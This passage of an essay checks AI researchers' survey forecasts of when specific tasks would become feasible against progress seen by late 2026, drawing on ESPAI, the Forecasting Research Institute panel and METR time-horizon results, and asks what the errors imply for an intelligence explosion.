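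Some of the forecasts are now old enough to check. Researchers estimated when tasks would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do them within a year if it chose to. Joshua Blake pointed out in the comments on Grace's post that this definition makes it easy to show that a forecast was too late but hard to show that it was too early, because a laboratory might be able to do something and never try. The table lists five tasks with the year in which the combined forecast for each reached 50%. The judgements about 2026 are estimates, since nobody has tested most of these tasks exactly as the questionnaire describes them.

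| Task | Round | Even chance by | Position by late 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a high-school history essay that would get high grades | 2016 | 2026 | Feasible by 2023 | About 3 years too late |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing store employee | 2016 | About 2022 | Respondents in 2023 still expected it in the future | Too early, by at least a year or two |
| Fine-tune an open language model without human help | 2023 | 2028 | Almost certainly feasible | Probably a few years too late |
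| Build a website that handles payments without human help | 2023 | 2028 | Probably feasible | Probably a few years too late |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics without human help | 2023 | After 2047 | Possibly feasible | More than 20 years too late, if so |

The verdict on fine-tuning follows from METR's test on the model-training contest, where even small gains are harder to get than raising an existing model's benchmark score. The verdict on the website is less certain. It relies on METR's finding that a leading model can complete software tasks that take human experts about three hours, which is roughly the work needed to build a simple site with a ready-made payment service.

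The mathematics forecast could be the worst of the five. Grace and colleagues' chart of the 2023 answers places this task after HLMI, which the combined forecast put at 2047. The L.A. Times reported in September 2026 that people were already using AI to answer mathematical questions that had been open for decades. That does not settle whether the forecast was wrong, because the questionnaire requires the system to work without further human input and gives the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, as examples. Respondents also expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it solved such a problem, and that order now looks doubtful.

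Two years later, experts still disagreed about what AI would achieve in mathematics. A panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The most optimistic quarter of experts put it at 81% and the least optimistic quarter at 30%, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports on his blog.

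The errors in the table go in both directions, as do the changes in forecasts for the larger set of tasks. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in 2016, respondents in the later rounds gave later dates for 15 and earlier dates for three, so by 2022 the early forecasts had mostly turned out too early. Between 2022 and 2023 the dates moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks, by an average of one year across all 32. Physical tasks such as laundry may have come more slowly than researchers expected, and digital tasks such as essays, code and proofs faster, but the table's five tasks are too few to establish that.

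If researchers' probabilities are accurate, about half of all tasks should become feasible before the year by which researchers gave them an even chance, and the rest later. Being two years out on website building is therefore not really a mistake. A fair score would have to cover all 39 tasks, and most of them do not reach an even chance in the forecasts until later this decade or the early 2030s.

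### Evidence from another expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is a cleaner test because its members forecast quantities that are later measured. They include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a round of questions that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

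One question concerned METR's estimate of the longest software task, measured in human working time, that an AI model can complete with 80% success. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos. Within 18 days, the best result had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected over eight months, and it had already passed the public's median forecast for December.

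Part of that jump may reflect when METR published its measurement rather than how fast the technology improved. The experts' forecast could not be scored until the end of the year, but it was very likely too low, because the best result needed to improve by only about 10% in the remaining seven months to exceed it.

The experts' longer forecast also looks slow. Their forecast of 3.4 hours implies that the time doubles roughly every seven months, which would bring it to eight hours in the second half of 2027. But the median expert gave an even chance of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. Either the experts expected progress to slow down a lot, or they did not check their two forecasts against each other.

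The panel's experts and ESPAI's respondents are different groups, but they overlap in profession and have revised their views in similar ways. Over nine months, the panel's experts raised their average estimate of AI's impact on society by 2040, and superforecasters raised theirs by about twice as much. ESPAI's combined forecast of when HLMI will arrive has moved earlier in every round since 2016. Forecasters who use their information well should be as likely to revise in one direction as the other, so repeated moves in one direction suggest that the forecasters are slow to adjust.

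### What past errors say about an intelligence explosion

The fact that researchers were too cautious about essays and software is weak evidence that they are also too cautious about an intelligence explosion, because the questions are different. Forecasting a task means judging how long existing methods will take to reach a known target. The questions about an explosion concern what happens after machines take over research, for which nobody has data. A researcher could be wrong by 20 years about the date of HLMI and still be right that progress afterwards would be gradual. ESPAI's results also show that the two views can change separately, since opinion of the feedback argument held steady in 2023 while the forecast date of HLMI moved much closer.

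AI may automate its own software research sooner than researchers expect if they underestimate its progress on digital work. But the chip factories, laboratories and supply chains needed for a tenfold speed-up in all technology may take longer than they expect if they underestimate how hard physical work is. The chance of an intelligence explosion of the kind ESPAI describes depends on both the software research and the physical infrastructure.

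HLMI will arrive only once, which also limits how well these forecasts can be judged. Suppose it arrives and technology does not speed up dramatically within two years. A researcher who gave such a speed-up a 20% chance would have given 80% to what happened, and one who gave it a 50% chance would have given 50%. The outcome would favour the first researcher by only 1.6 to 1, which is too little to show that either was the better forecaster.
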